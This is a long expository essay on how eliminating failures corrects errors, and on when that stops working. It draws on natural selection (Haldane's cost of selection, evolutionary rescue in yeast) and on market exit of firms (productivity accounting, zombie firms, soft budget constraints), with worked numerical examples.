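# Correcting Errors by Eliminating Failures, and When It Stops Working

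## How eliminating failures corrects errors nobody understands

Selection by elimination corrects errors when faulty units fail and disappear and the surviving units spread, either because they grow or because others copy them. A unit is whatever fails or survives, such as an organism, a firm, an aircraft design or, in the extreme case, a civilization. Natural selection works this way on organisms, and bankruptcy works this way on firms. Both work even if nobody knows what was wrong with the units that disappeared.

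Eliminating failures corrects errors in three steps. Units differ from one another, some fail because of those differences, and their replacements are patterned on the survivors. The usual biological statement of this process comes from Richard Lewontin, who reduced Darwin's argument to three principles in 1970. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* lists them: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring inherit fitness from their parents. Philosophers have since found problem cases, such as populations that satisfy all three principles and still do not evolve, but the principles are adequate as an outline of how correction happens.

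The steps do not require genes. Boatbuilders can improve their designs without understanding hydrodynamics by copying the boats that come back. Polynesian explorers sailed long, dangerous routes to settle empty islands in the Pacific, and *Agentic processes in cultural evolution* treats it as plausible that crews with better boats survived more often to pass on their designs. The French philosopher Alain had a similar view of fishing boats. *From technique to normativity* quotes his pupil Georges Canguilhem, who reported that Alain thought hulls suit the sea so well because builders kept copying the shapes that proved best when tested by use and the environment.

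The economist Alchian (1950) gives a pure example in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. Thousands of travelers set out from Chicago on roads they pick at random. Only one road has gasoline stations, and none of the travelers knows which. Before long, everyone still moving is on that road. An observer who arrived then might credit these drivers with foresight, but they were only lucky. If the gasoline then moves to a different road, the traffic moves too, although no driver has changed course. The cars on the old road stop, and some of those stranded on the new one start again. Alchian writes that survivors may look as though they had adapted to their environment when in truth "the environment has adopted them".

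Alchian's travelers never copy one another, so his example lacks the last step, imitation. He added it in his wider theory of firms, where managers imitate whatever successful rivals seem to have in common. Even with imitation, elimination can only pick from what somebody has already tried. Blume and Easley (2007) point out in *Market Competition and Selection* that if no firm maximizes profit, competition cannot select one that does, and the survivors need only be better than their actual rivals.

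Survival alone also doesn't show that anything has improved. Alchian used a game from the mathematician Émile Borel in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the loser of the first toss draws level. After ten years, about a hundred of the million pairs would still be playing, but they would have lasted by luck, so there would be nothing about them worth copying.

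### Elimination, study and foresight

People also correct errors by studying failures after they happen, or by foreseeing and preventing them. When survivors work out the cause of a failure, one accident may be enough to correct every unit of the same kind. Foresight can prevent even the first accident. Unlike elimination, both methods require an idea of the cause that is at least roughly right.

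The philosopher Daniel Dennett divided animals in a related way, as Godfrey-Smith describes in *Towers and Trees* (2018). Darwinian creatures adapt only through mutation and natural selection. Skinnerian creatures also learn by trial and error within their own lifetimes, and Popperian creatures can test an option without performing it. These categories match study and foresight only loosely, since an animal can learn which lever to avoid without knowing why.

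Nassim Taleb, an essayist on risk, thinks that study matters less than people suppose. In a passage from his book *Skin in the Game* that Arnold Kling quotes in a review for Econlib, Taleb writes that people do not learn so much from mistakes, and that "it is the system that learns", by removing those who are prone to a given class of mistake. This is learning only in a loose sense, because the mix of units has changed but perhaps nobody can say how, and so nobody can apply the correction to a slightly different case.

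The history of the steam boiler shows that foresight and study can also fail to prevent accidents. Nancy Leveson, a computer scientist who works on safety, tells it in an article reprinted in the IEEE Product Safety Engineering Society's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). James Watt kept his engines at low pressure, between 5 and 15 pounds per square inch, because he correctly expected higher pressures to cause explosions. His campaign slowed the adoption of high-pressure steam in England, but after his patent expired in 1800, other engineers built the engines he had refused to build, and steamboats began to blow up. Engineers studied the wrecks and added safety valves and lead plugs meant to melt when a boiler overheated. The number of explosions kept rising, partly because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler until well after the middle of the nineteenth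 century, and partly because they had misjudged the people who would use their machines and the conditions of use.

Bickhard and Campbell (2003) argue in *Variations in Variation and Selection* that when a process regularly satisfies some requirement, the explanation is either accident or selection among variants. They don't count foresight as a third explanation, because it must itself have come from accident or earlier selection. On this account, Watt's fear of high pressure came from earlier trials and errors. That may be true, but the argument concerns where knowledge comes from, and an engineer who already has the knowledge can use it to prevent the next boiler failure, whatever the knowledge's origin.

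When people improve things, elimination and study are also hard to separate. Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It* describes an experiment in which students improved a wheel by adjusting weights on it, though they understood the physics poorly. Olivier Morin objected in the article that an imperfect understanding is still an understanding, since the students had avoided changes that reduced both the wheel's acceleration and its speed. People seldom tinker with no insight at all, so purely blind elimination is a limiting case. A calculation is the easiest way to see how much it can do.

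### A thousand workshops

Suppose a region has 1,000 independent workshops, each with its own boiler. In 100 of them, the boiler has a hidden fault that has a 20% chance of destroying the workshop each year. The other 900 boilers are sound, and nobody can tell which boilers are faulty. At the end of each year, newcomers replace the lost workshops, and each newcomer copies a randomly chosen surviving workshop, including its boiler.

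In the first year about 20 workshops explode. That leaves 80 faulty ones and 900 sound ones. The 20 newcomers copy from these 980, so one or two of them will copy the fault, and the region starts its second year with about 82 faulty boilers. In general, if *p* is the faulty share in one year, the share in the next is

*p′* = 0.8*p* / (1 − 0.2*p*)

The top line is the faulty workshops that survive, and the bottom line is all the survivors. Copying at random restores the total without changing the proportions. The ratio of faulty to sound boilers therefore shrinks by a fifth every year. It begins at 1 to 9 and is about 1 to 84 after ten years.

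| Years elapsed | Faulty boilers (of 1,000) | Workshops lost so far |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 82 | 20 |
| 2 | 66 | 36 |
| 5 | 35 | 69 |
| 10 | 12 | 93 |

These figures are averages, and individual runs would vary. The faulty share has fallen from 10% to about 1.2%, but boiler failures have destroyed about 93 workshops and harmed the people inside. Nobody in the region can say what was wrong with the old boilers, and a dozen owners still have one.

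The result depends on what the newcomers copy. If each owner who lost a workshop rebuilt it from the old drawings, fault included, there would always be 100 faulty boilers and 20 explosions a year. The result also depends on the failure rate. A fault with only a 1% chance of destroying a workshop each year would take about 220 years to fall to the same 1.2%.

If all 1,000 workshops instead share one large boiler with the original fault, each year there is an 80% chance that nothing happens and a 20% chance that the boiler bursts and destroys every workshop. The fault is never corrected, because all the workshops do equally well until the boiler bursts, and then none is left to copy. The workshops have about an 11% chance of lasting ten years, and even then the boiler would still have the fault.

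To make the comparison fairer, suppose the shared boiler is not certain to be faulty but has a one-in-ten chance, since only one in ten workshops had a faulty boiler before. The expected loss in the first year is then 20 workshops, exactly as with separate boilers, and over ten years it is about 89, slightly fewer than the 93 lost with separate boilers. The averages are similar, but separate boilers fail a few at a time, and each group of failures leaves the region a little safer. With the shared boiler, there is a 9% chance over ten years of losing every workshop and a 91% chance that no workshop is lost and no error is corrected. Elimination could still work among a thousand regions that each had a shared boiler, because it would then remove whole regions, but it cannot work when there is only one region.

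### What the workshops needed

The separate workshops improved because their failures stayed local, recurred under similar conditions, appeared in time, harmed the workshop at fault, and left surviving workshops to replace those that failed. Any one of these conditions can stop holding while the others still hold.

Morone and Woodhouse (1988), in *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulates risky technologies, observe that the "trials" in some environmental policies cover the entire globe and put billions of people at risk together. Failures in such trials do not stay local, and no unaffected region is left to compare with or copy.

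Recurrence matters because elimination fits units to the conditions in which they were failing. Suppose the region changed its coal every year, and boilers that were safe on one coal burst on the next. Copying last year's surviving boilers would then cause more boilers to burst this year. Alchian saw the same difficulty for any single firm trying to improve by trial and error. He wrote that "Trial and error becomes survival or death" once the environment shifts, because the firm can no longer compare the results of different actions.

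Errors can also spread when the failures they cause come late. Morone and Woodhouse report that persuasive evidence of harm took about twenty-five years to accumulate for the pesticide DDT, and longer for lead and asbestos. If the region's faulty boilers ran perfectly for twenty-five years before the first explosion, newcomers would keep copying them all that time. If the faulty boilers were also cheaper than the sound ones, their share would grow. Late errors are even harder to catch when there are many products to monitor. When Morone and Woodhouse wrote, American industry was using more than sixty thousand chemicals, far too many to watch each one closely.

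The example assumes that the owner of a bad boiler loses the workshop. Taleb argues that a society learns only where the people who take a risk suffer the harm from it. On the steamboats, passengers and crew suffered it. A boilermaker whose product kills strangers on a distant river may stay in business for years, and as long as customers keep buying, the explosions kill passengers and crew without removing the boilermaker who made the error.

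The last condition is that a failure must leave enough of the larger system intact to continue and try again. If each explosion poisoned the site and prevented rebuilding, the faulty share would fall just as fast, but the region would end the decade with 911 workshops instead of 1,000. A region with more faults might run out of workshops before it eliminated them. New workshops must also copy existing boilers accurately but not perfectly. Newcomers who garbled every drawing would introduce faults as quickly as the explosions removed them, while perfect copyists would never produce a better boiler than the best one they started with. Bickhard and Campbell compare the growth of a crystal, which needs a moderate temperature because nothing stays in place with too much heat and no new arrangement can form with too little.

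Where these conditions fail, correction has to come from study or foresight. Morone and Woodhouse found that American regulators had often limited the possible damage in advance and tested for harm before experience revealed it, though they had expected to find that the regulators had done this badly. Such methods matter most for three kinds of failure, which can overlap. After an irreversible failure, the earlier state cannot be restored and no further try is possible, which gamblers call ruin. In a correlated failure, many units fail together from a shared cause, as the workshops on the single boiler did. A civilization-wide failure strikes the whole society, including the people who would otherwise have examined the wreckage and copied the survivors, and there is no known second civilization from which to start again.

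## Natural selection: how it removes harmful traits and how many deaths that takes

The formula for the thousand workshops also describes the simplest case of natural selection. A bacterium has one copy of each gene, and its offspring inherit its genes almost exactly. Suppose a gene has two variants, and the worse one lowers an individual's chance of surviving to reproduce by a fraction *s*, which geneticists call the selection coefficient. If the worse variant's share of the population is *q* in one generation, its share in the next is

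*q′* = (1 − *s*)*q* / (1 − *sq*)

Setting *s* = 0.2 gives the workshop formula. For a milder case, suppose 500 of 1,000 bacteria carry a variant that lowers survival by 10%. If all the others survive, 450 carriers and 500 others remain, so the variant's share falls from 50% to 47.4%. The share falls to 26% after ten generations, 11% after twenty and 1% after forty-four.

Animals and most plants have two copies of each gene, one from each parent, which can greatly slow the removal of a harmful variant. A recessive variant harms only individuals with two copies of it. If the variant makes up 1% of all copies of the gene, about 198 individuals in 10,000 have one copy and are healthy, and only one has two. Even if that one always dies, the variant's share falls only to 0.99% in the next generation and takes a hundred generations to halve. Mutation also keeps producing new copies, so a harmful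 variant usually persists at a low level.

### When luck outweighs selection

In a small population, luck can matter more than a slight difference in survival. Suppose a variant with *s* = 0.001 makes up half of a population of 100. Selection lowers its share by an average of 0.025 percentage points per generation, while chance differences in who leaves offspring typically move it about 5 points up or down. Geneticists call these random changes drift. Selection always acts in the same direction, but its effect would take tens of thousands of generations to show, and drift usually eliminates one variant or the other within a few hundred. In a population of 10,000, drift moves the share by only about half a point per generation, so selection eventually has the larger effect.

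Tanaka and Wahl (2022), in *Surviving environmental change*, use the rule of thumb that a harmful variant is effectively neutral when the population is smaller than 1/*s*, which is 1,000 individuals in this example. In their model, mutation turns each variant into the other at the same rate. Very small populations end up with almost entirely one variant, which is the harmful one nearly half the time.

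### Haldane's count of the deaths

Natural selection removes a variant through deaths, and the geneticist J.B.S. Haldane calculated how many deaths this takes. His 1957 paper *The Cost of Natural Selection*, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990), begins with the peppered moth. Light moths were hard to see on lichen-covered trees until industrial smoke killed the lichens and blackened the trunks. Birds then ate the light moths, and a dark variant spread. The naturalist Bernard Kettlewell had shown that the share of the more conspicuous moths could halve in a day. Haldane wrote that if ten other independent traits had come under equally strong selection at once, only one in 1,024 of the original type would have survived and the species would presumably have died out, though it could well have survived ten such episodes in different centuries.

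To count the deaths, start with the bacteria. In each generation, the deaths due to selection are a fraction *sq* of the population. Haldane added these fractions over all the generations until the worse variant was gone:

*D* = *s*(*q*₀ + *q*₁ + *q*₂ + …) ≈ −ln *p*₀

Here *D* is the total number of deaths, measured in multiples of the population, and *p*₀ is the share of the better variant at the start. *D* does not depend on the selection coefficient as long as the coefficient is small, because a milder disadvantage kills fewer individuals per generation but takes more generations to disappear. The workshops follow the same rule. With 90% of the boilers sound at the start, −ln 0.9 is about 0.105, so the fault destroys about 105 workshops before it disappears, 93 of them in the first ten years. A fault that destroyed only 1% of the affected workshops each year would also destroy about 105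 in total.

Selection takes many more deaths when the better variant starts out rare. If one individual in 10,000 has it, *D* is 9.2, so the total deaths are more than nine times the population. Removing a rare fault takes far fewer deaths than replacing a trait that almost every individual has.

For organisms with two copies of each gene, Haldane found that *D* usually lies between 10 and 100, and he took 30 as representative. These "deaths" include offspring that are never born because their parents are less fertile. If a species replaces one gene variant every *n* generations on average, selective deaths must average 30/*n* of its population per generation. Haldane thought a rate of about 10% was plausible over the long run, which gives *n* = 300. The 10% was his judgment of how much selection species usually undergo, not a measurement, and he wrote that his conclusions would "probably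 need drastic revision".

*Substitution load revisited* (Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel, 2025) clarifies later revisions to Haldane's argument. Warren Ewens objected that Haldane had compared the average individual with an ideal one carrying every improved variant then spreading, who may not exist. Ewens's method instead uses the best individual likely to be alive, which allows a replacement about every 20 generations in a population of a million with *s* = 0.01. John Maynard Smith argued that one death can count toward several replacements if selection removes individuals who carry many inferior variants. In his model, the worst half of the population died each generation and the survivors could always restore the numbers, so it is unclear how much of the faster pace came from removing many inferior variants together and how much from unlimited fertility.

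Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein derived a limit on the rate of gene replacement without assuming an ideal individual. Selective deaths cannot exceed the population's surplus offspring. If each adult leaves 1.1 offspring after accidental deaths, replacements must be at least 97 generations apart.

That calculation still uses Haldane's 10%. Matheson and colleagues tested that figure on data from an experiment in which researchers grew 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed, under eight combinations of place, water and crowding. Selection accounted for 8.5% to 95% of the deaths, with the highest share among crowded, dry plants in Madrid. The growing conditions were artificial and a cress plant makes many seeds, so the result does not apply to slow-breeding mammals. But it removes the reason for treating 10% as a general ceiling.

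Frozen Evolution's *Haldane's dilemma applies only to hard selection* raises another objection, that some of the deaths selection requires would have happened anyway. Under hard selection, an individual that falls below some standard dies, however few competitors it has. Under soft selection, individuals compete for a fixed number of places. If 10,000 seedlings compete for room for 100 trees, 9,900 will die whatever their genes are, and selection affects only which ones. Haldane had partly allowed for this, noting that in crowded habitats a moderate loss of reproductive capacity barely changes a species' numbers.

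Haldane's count of deaths per gene replacement has held up better than his limit on the speed of evolution. The deaths have to come from a surplus of offspring beyond those needed to maintain the population, and how fast a species can change depends on the size of that surplus. A species whose environment has just become much worse may have no surplus.

### The race against extinction

Biologists speak of evolutionary rescue when a shrinking population adapts fast enough to survive. Orr and Unckless (2014), in *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, follow Maynard Smith in treating it as a race against extinction. In their model the environment changes suddenly, and ordinary individuals no longer replace themselves, so their numbers fall by a fraction *r* each generation. A rare variant has an advantage *s* over them. If *s* is greater than *r*, carriers of the variant increase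 while everyone else declines. The probability of rescue is approximately

*P* = 1 − exp(−2(*s* − *r*)*N*(*p*₀ + *u*/*r*))

*N* is the population when the environment changes, and *p*₀ is the share that already has the rescuing variant, so *Np*₀ copies are present at the start. Mutation produces the variant at rate *u* and is expected to add *Nu*/*r* new copies before the population dies out. Each copy, old or new, has a chance of about 2(*s* − *r*) of escaping accidental loss while it is rare. The exponential is the chance that every copy is lost, so 1 minus the exponential is the chance that at least one survives.

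Suppose the population shrinks by 1% per generation (*r* = 0.01), the variant has a 2% advantage (*s* = 0.02), one individual in 10,000 already has it, and mutation produces it once in a million births. Each copy then has a 2% chance of founding a lasting lineage.

| Population at the change | Copies already present | New copies expected | Chance of rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 4% |
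| 100,000 | 10 | 10 | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 100 | 98% |

The larger population gains little extra time. At a decline of 1% per generation, 10,000 individuals dwindle to one in about 900 generations, and a million do so in about 1,400. The larger population's advantage is that the same variant arises in it a hundred times as often. A more severe change makes rescue less likely because it lowers each copy's chance of success and leaves fewer parents to produce new copies. If *r* rises to 0.015, the chance of rescue for the million falls from 98% to 81%, and if *r* exceeds *s*, the variant cannot save the population.

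The formula assumes that a suitable variant exists. Wahl and Campos (2023) found in *Evolutionary rescue on genotypic fitness landscapes* that the chance of rescue always falls when only a limited set of mutations is available, as with resistance to many antibiotics. A higher mutation rate makes rescue more likely up to a point, but mutations also do damage, and at a high enough rate the population cannot grow. Most models leave out this damage, which Tuffaha and Wahl (2025) include in *The role of environmental stress in promoting mutators through evolutionary rescue*.

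The formula also assumes that the rescuing variant starts out rare. Tanaka and Wahl dropped that assumption and found that extinction risk can be highest at intermediate population sizes. If the variant was slightly harmful before the change, a large population still has many copies of it, even if only a small share of individuals carry it. A very small population may by chance consist almost entirely of carriers. An intermediate population can be large enough for selection to have removed the variant but too small for mutation to produce it again in time.

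### Yeast in salt

Graham Bell and Andrew Gonzalez of McGill University tested these ideas on yeast, using salt as the deadly change. Bell describes the experiments in *Evolutionary Rescue* (2017), a review of the field. In the first, published in 2009, they put yeast populations of different sizes into very salty medium. Rare resistant cells were already present, and larger populations survived more often, as the theory predicts.

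A second study, published in 2011, used a robot that worked around the clock for several months. McGill University reports that the robot let the two biologists follow more than 2,000 populations. Each well of a plastic plate held a local population of yeast, and the salt concentration rose from one side of the plate to the other. On some plates the populations stayed isolated, and on others 5% of the cells moved between wells in each growth cycle. Populations at the salty edge were rescued about twice as often when cells moved between wells, because yeast that had partly adapted in moderately salty wells could colonize saltier ones.

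Gonzalez and Bell (2013), in *Evolutionary rescue and adaptation to abrupt environmental change*, tested whether exposure to milder stress helps a population survive worse stress later. They kept hundreds of populations of two yeast species at various survivable salt levels for about a hundred generations, then moved them to 150 grams per liter, a concentration that killed their ancestors. Populations from saltier conditions were more likely to survive in baker's yeast, but less likely to survive in its close wild relative, *Saccharomyces paradoxus*. Bell tentatively suggests that the results differed because baker's yeast tolerated salt much better to begin with.

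An experiment on bacteria gives a rough check on the formula. *Evolutionary rescue in populations of Pseudomonas fluorescens across an antibiotic gradient* reports that 3 of 47 small populations survived exposure to the antibiotic streptomycin, compared with 25 of 48 populations with 7.5 times the volume. If population size is proportional to volume, the formula uses the small populations' 6% survival rate to predict a rate of about 39% for the large ones. The observed rate was 52%, which is reasonably close given that the prediction is based on only three surviving populations.

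Evidence from the wild is more limited. Extinction is partly a matter of chance, so measuring its probability takes many replicate populations, and *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* adds that in the field it is hard to rule out that a population recovered because conditions improved. Bell describes some likely rescues. When a parasitic fly that finds male crickets by their song reached Hawaii, a mutation that silenced the males spread within 20 generations. He also describes how an introduced fungus eradicated the chestnut throughout its range. Chestnuts, like other trees, have very long generations, and resistance apparently did not evolve. Overall, he judges that rescue fails much more often than it succeeds.

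### Dangers too rare and harms too late

Natural selection acts on the conditions each generation experiences, so it can favor traits that are fatal under rare conditions. Haaland and Botero (2019), in *Alternative responses to rare selection events are differentially vulnerable to changes*, simulated up to 5,000 birds nesting in reeds. Low nests were safer from predators, but an occasional flood destroyed every affected nest below a certain height. Birds that nested at that height lost 40% of their young every season, whether or not there was a flood.

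After 2,000 generations, the birds nested on the ground if they bred many times in a lifetime or if floods hit only some of the nests. They nested above the water if floods were frequent and struck every nest, and the birds had few chances to breed. Nesting higher gave up some success in ordinary years for safety in bad ones, which biologists call bet-hedging. The danger arose when floods struck every nest but came in only 5% of years, and the birds bred only once or twice. Ground-nesters often took over during the long dry intervals, and the next floods could wipe out the population.

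Between floods, selection removes the birds that are prepared for one, and it can do so quickly. By a rough calculation, if one bird in 5,000 nests on the ground and the rest nest at flood height, the ground-nesters make up half the population after about 17 generations, and about one high-nester is left after 33. Floods come every 20 generations on average, but about 18% of the gaps between them last at least 33 generations. The same takeover would happen more slowly in the simulation, where nest height changed in small steps.

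Selection does not act against a variant that kills its carriers after their last offspring, unless those carriers would have helped to raise the young. Haldane measured selection by counting each parent once for every offspring, and these later deaths leave that count unchanged, however many there are. Peter Medawar and George Williams built the evolutionary theory of ageing on this point in the 1950s.

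In a hypothetical population, animals never weaken with age and breed at the same rate every year, and a tenth die each year from accidents and predators. Only about 12% reach the age of twenty, so a newborn can expect to have 12% of its offspring after that age. A variant that killed every carrier at twenty would therefore have a selection coefficient of 0.12. If it killed at forty, the coefficient would be 0.015, and at eighty it would be about 0.0002, too small for selection to outweigh genetic drift in a population of fewer than about 4,600. Variants that kill late can accumulate even in animals that did not age to begin with.

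Williams added that the same variant may help its carriers early in life and harm them later. In this example, a variant that raised fertility in youth enough to add 1% to lifetime offspring would spread even if it killed every carrier at eighty.

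## Bankruptcy: how market exit removes failing firms, and what keeps them alive

When a firm fails, its workers can look for other jobs, and its creditors can sell its machines to someone who may use them better. Economists call a firm's disappearance "exit", whether through bankruptcy, closure or takeover. Exit can still be hard on the people involved. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, report that more than one American job in ten disappeared each year, and that plant closures caused about 20% of manufacturing job losses measured over one year and about 40% of those measured over five years.

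### Which firms the market keeps

Alchian argued that the market keeps firms that make a profit and removes those that make losses, whatever reasoning led to either result. Suppose wages rise, and every employer says in a survey that this has not changed how many people the firm employs. Firms with many workers per machine now have higher costs than their rivals, so more of them fail. The average surviving firm has fewer workers per machine, although no manager has changed anything. An economist could have predicted this without knowing what the managers thought.

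In Borel's coin-tossing game, where only luck determines how long a pair of players lasts, about a dozen of the million pairs would still be playing after a thousand years if players left the game to their heirs. The number of surviving pairs falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of time, so a pair that has lasted ten years has an even chance of lasting thirty more. Old firms could therefore fail less often than young ones even if none had learned anything. Alchian thought that nobody could infer skill from the fact that a firm had survived a hundred years without knowing how many firms had started and how large and frequent their risks had been.

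Removing unprofitable firms improves an industry only if the profitable ones keep doing what made them profitable. Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, objected that Alchian's argument depends on something like heredity, in that firms must retain successful behavior, and it must spread as they grow or as others copy them. If every firm chose its methods afresh each year, eliminating one year's losers would not improve the next year's results. Nelson and Winter (1982), in *An evolutionary theory of economic change*, identified a counterpart to heredity in routines, a firm's habitual ways of doing things. Much of the knowledge in a routine is tacit, so people can use it without being able to write it down. Routines therefore tend to persist within a firm, but rivals struggle to copy them exactly.

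Even when firms retain their methods, the market may keep the wrong firms. In Nelson and Winter's model, which holds prices fixed, firms grow by reinvesting their profits, and those that maximize profit eventually dominate. Blume and Easley let prices respond to firms' growth. As one kind of firm expands, it can push down the price of what it sells and push up the price of what it buys, until another kind becomes more profitable. The ranking of firms by profitability may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones.

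Random losses can also bankrupt a firm that serves its owners well, a problem Blume and Easley take from work by Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner. A firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of bad years will exhaust the reserve. A firm that hoards cash may survive longer while serving its owners worse.

Investors could help by moving their money to better firms, but whether they do depends on which investors keep their wealth. Markets are complete when people can trade claims on every possible future event. In such markets, among equally patient investors, only those with accurate beliefs keep their wealth in the long run. Real markets are incomplete, which means over-optimistic investors may bid asset prices so high that better-informed investors choose to spend more and save less, and gradually lose their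 influence. Blume and Easley conclude that market selection works much as Alchian's followers supposed in some economies and fails in others.

### How much closures correct

Foster and colleagues estimated how much of an industry's improvement comes from replacing bad plants. They define an industry's productivity *P* as the average productivity *p* of its plants, weighted by each plant's share *s* of output. With 0 marking the start of a period and 1 the end, the change in productivity is

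Δ*P* = Σ *s*₀Δ*p* + Σ (*p*₀ − *P*₀)Δ*s* + Σ Δ*p*Δ*s* + Σ *s*₁(*p*₁ − *P*₀) − Σ *s*₀(*p*₀ − *P*₀)

The first three sums cover plants that stay open, the fourth covers new plants, and the last covers plants that close. Suppose an industry has three plants, then plant C closes and plant D opens.

| Plant | Share before | Productivity before | Share after | Productivity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 100 | 40% | 108 |
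| B | 40% | 105 | 50% | 113 |
| C | 10% | 80 | – | – |
| D | – | – | 10% | 103 |

Average productivity rises from 100 to 110. Improvement inside A and B accounts for 7.2 of the ten points (90% of output times 8). B was more productive than A from the start, so the increase in its share adds 0.5. The third sum measures whether the plants that improved most also grew most, and it is zero here because A and B improved equally. The new plant adds 0.3, and closing C adds 2.0 because C was 20 points below average. Entry and exit combined ("net entry") contribute 2.3 points, or 23% of the growth.

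The figure for American manufacturing is similar. Foster and colleagues found that net entry contributed 26% of productivity growth between 1977 and 1987. Improvement within surviving plants contributed 48%, or 65% by a second method that is less sensitive to data errors. Low-productivity plants were more likely to close than more productive plants of the same size and age. Over five-year periods, net entry contributed a larger share in downturns than in the boom of the mid-1980s.

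Net entry contributes a larger share of productivity growth in fast-growing economies. In *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth*, Asturias, Hur and colleagues (2015) applied the same method to Chile and South Korea and collected comparable results from other countries. Where output per working-age person grew by less than 4% a year, net entry contributed 12% to 35% of manufacturing productivity growth, with an average of 22%. Most of the growth came from plants that stayed open. In faster-growing economies, net entry contributed 37% to 58%, with the highest figures in China and a range of 37% to 50% in Chile and Korea.

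One study of China attributed 72% of growth to firms entering and exiting, but it covered nine years, and the share is larger over longer periods because the effects of entry and exit accumulate. In a model that Asturias and colleagues fitted to the American economy, the same steady growth gives a share of 25% over five years and 41% over ten. Adjusted to five years, the Chinese figures are 54% and 58%.

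Net entry also combines the arrival of good plants with the removal of bad ones, and only the removal counts as elimination. The figures for Chile and Korea separate the two. This table gives productivity relative to the industry average at the start of each period.

| Period | New plants | Closing plants | Net entry's share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, 1995–98 | +28.1% | −5.7% | 50% |
| Chile, 2001–06 | +6.8% | +0.9% | 23% |
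| Korea, 1992–97 | +15.0% | −10.5% | 48% |
| Korea, 2001–06 | +7.3% | −18.9% | 37% |
| Korea, 2009–14 | −2.4% | −10.5% | 25% |

In Chile after 2001, the plants that closed were slightly more productive than average, so closures lowered productivity and newcomers supplied the whole gain. The reverse happened in Korea after 2009. Multiplying these productivity gaps by the plants' market shares suggests that closures alone contributed from −2% to about 33% of productivity growth.

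These percentages come from an accounting breakdown, which does not show what would have happened without closures. Fear of bankruptcy may have driven some of the improvement inside surviving plants. The link with fast growth also does not prove that entry and exit caused that growth. In the model of Asturias and colleagues, making it cheaper to start a firm raises productivity by bringing in more competitors, but easier access to better technology can raise productivity first and attract competitors afterward.

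### Why failing firms stay open

Market exit cannot remove a failing firm if somebody always pays its bills. The Hungarian economist János Kornai observed that state-owned firms in socialist economies seldom had to limit their spending to what they earned, because the state would cover their losses with subsidies, credit or favorable prices. He called this a soft budget constraint.

*Soft Budget Constraint Theories* (Maskin and Xu, 2001) explains why even a lender who cares only about profit may keep funding a failing project. Suppose a project needs $1 million this year and another $1 million next year, and will then repay $1.5 million. It loses half a million, so no bank would knowingly start it. But suppose the bank cannot tell it from a good one-year project until the first million is gone. Stopping then would lose the whole million, while lending the second million would cut the total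 loss to half a million, so the bank lends again. Entrepreneurs with bad projects can foresee this, so they apply for the first loan.

Smaller banks can make a firm's budget constraint harder. If the first bank has only $1 million, the entrepreneur needs a second lender to finish the project, and that lender will want a share of the repayment. The first bank then has less reason to supervise the project closely, which lowers the expected repayment and may make the second loan unprofitable. Entrepreneurs who expect to run out of funding halfway do not apply. In this theory, the threat of failure deters them before any firm fails, but only if lenders cannot change their minds later. Maskin and Xu infer that exposing state firms to competition is not enough while one central lender still finances them. Market economies have soft budget constraints too, most visibly when governments rescue many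 banks at once.

Firms that survive this way are often called zombies. Definitions vary, but a firm usually counts as a zombie if its earnings have not covered the interest on its debt for two or three years in a row. Banerjee and Hofmann (2022), in *Corporate Zombies*, also require a low stock-market valuation, to exclude young companies that investors expect to become profitable. They found that the share of zombies among listed firms in 14 advanced economies rose from about 4% in the late 1980s to 15% in 2017. Of all the firms that became zombies during that period, about 25% had left the market by 2017 and 60% had recovered, but recovered firms were three times as likely to become zombies in the following year as firms that had never been zombies.

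More recent figures are higher in some countries. Park (2026), in *Nearly 28% of listed Korean firms are 'zombie companies'*, reports an industry federation's estimate that 27.6% of listed South Korean firms were zombies in 2025, up from 11.8% in 2017. The American share was 30.7%. The federation's test does not account for stock-market valuation, so it probably counts some young technology companies whose investors expected early losses. Kosdaq, the Korean exchange with more such companies, had a share of 32.6%, nearly double that of the main exchange.

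Weak banks are one reason zombie firms last. A bank short of capital may lend a failing customer the money to pay its interest, a practice called evergreening, because admitting that the loan is bad would force the bank to record a loss. Hofmann, Liu and Shim (2026), in *Zombie firms in emerging Asia*, studied ten Asian economies, where the zombie share rose from about 11% of firms in 2008 to 17% in 2021. The zombies paid slightly lower interest rates than healthy firms (5.4% against 6.0%), although they were riskier. About 95% were still zombies a year later, but the definition inflates that figure because a firm had to cover its interest for three consecutive years to lose the label.

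The share of zombie firms in Canada fell during the pandemic, even though emergency support had seemed likely to raise it, since governments gave it without knowing which firms were viable. Statistics Canada's *Did the COVID-19 pandemic zombify the economy?* (2025) defines zombies as firms at least ten years old that have failed to cover their interest for three years, and reports that their share fell from 5.6% in 2019 to 4.4% in 2022. Of the firms that were zombies in 2019, 34.4% had exited three years later, compared with an average of 28.8% over earlier three-year periods. Most of the fall came from healthy firms closing when they would previously have become zombies. Wage subsidies, rent assistance and loans kept some zombies going but mainly helped healthy firms stay healthy and zombies recover. The full study, *Firm Performance, Business Supports and Zombification over the Pandemic*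 (Amundsen, Lafrance-Cooke and Leung, 2025), describes the result as a cleansing effect.

In Canada before the pandemic, exit was also only loosely related to poor performance. Within three years, 28.8% of zombies exited, compared with 21.2% of other firms. Nearly half of the zombies recovered over the same period, so a market that closed every zombie immediately would have destroyed many firms whose troubles were temporary.

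### Harms larger than the firm

Bankruptcy can make owners pay for their mistakes only up to the value of what they own. Lawyers call a party judgment-proof when it cannot pay what a court says it owes. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) points out that someone with $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a $100,000 liability exactly like one that creates a $30,000 liability. His larger example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

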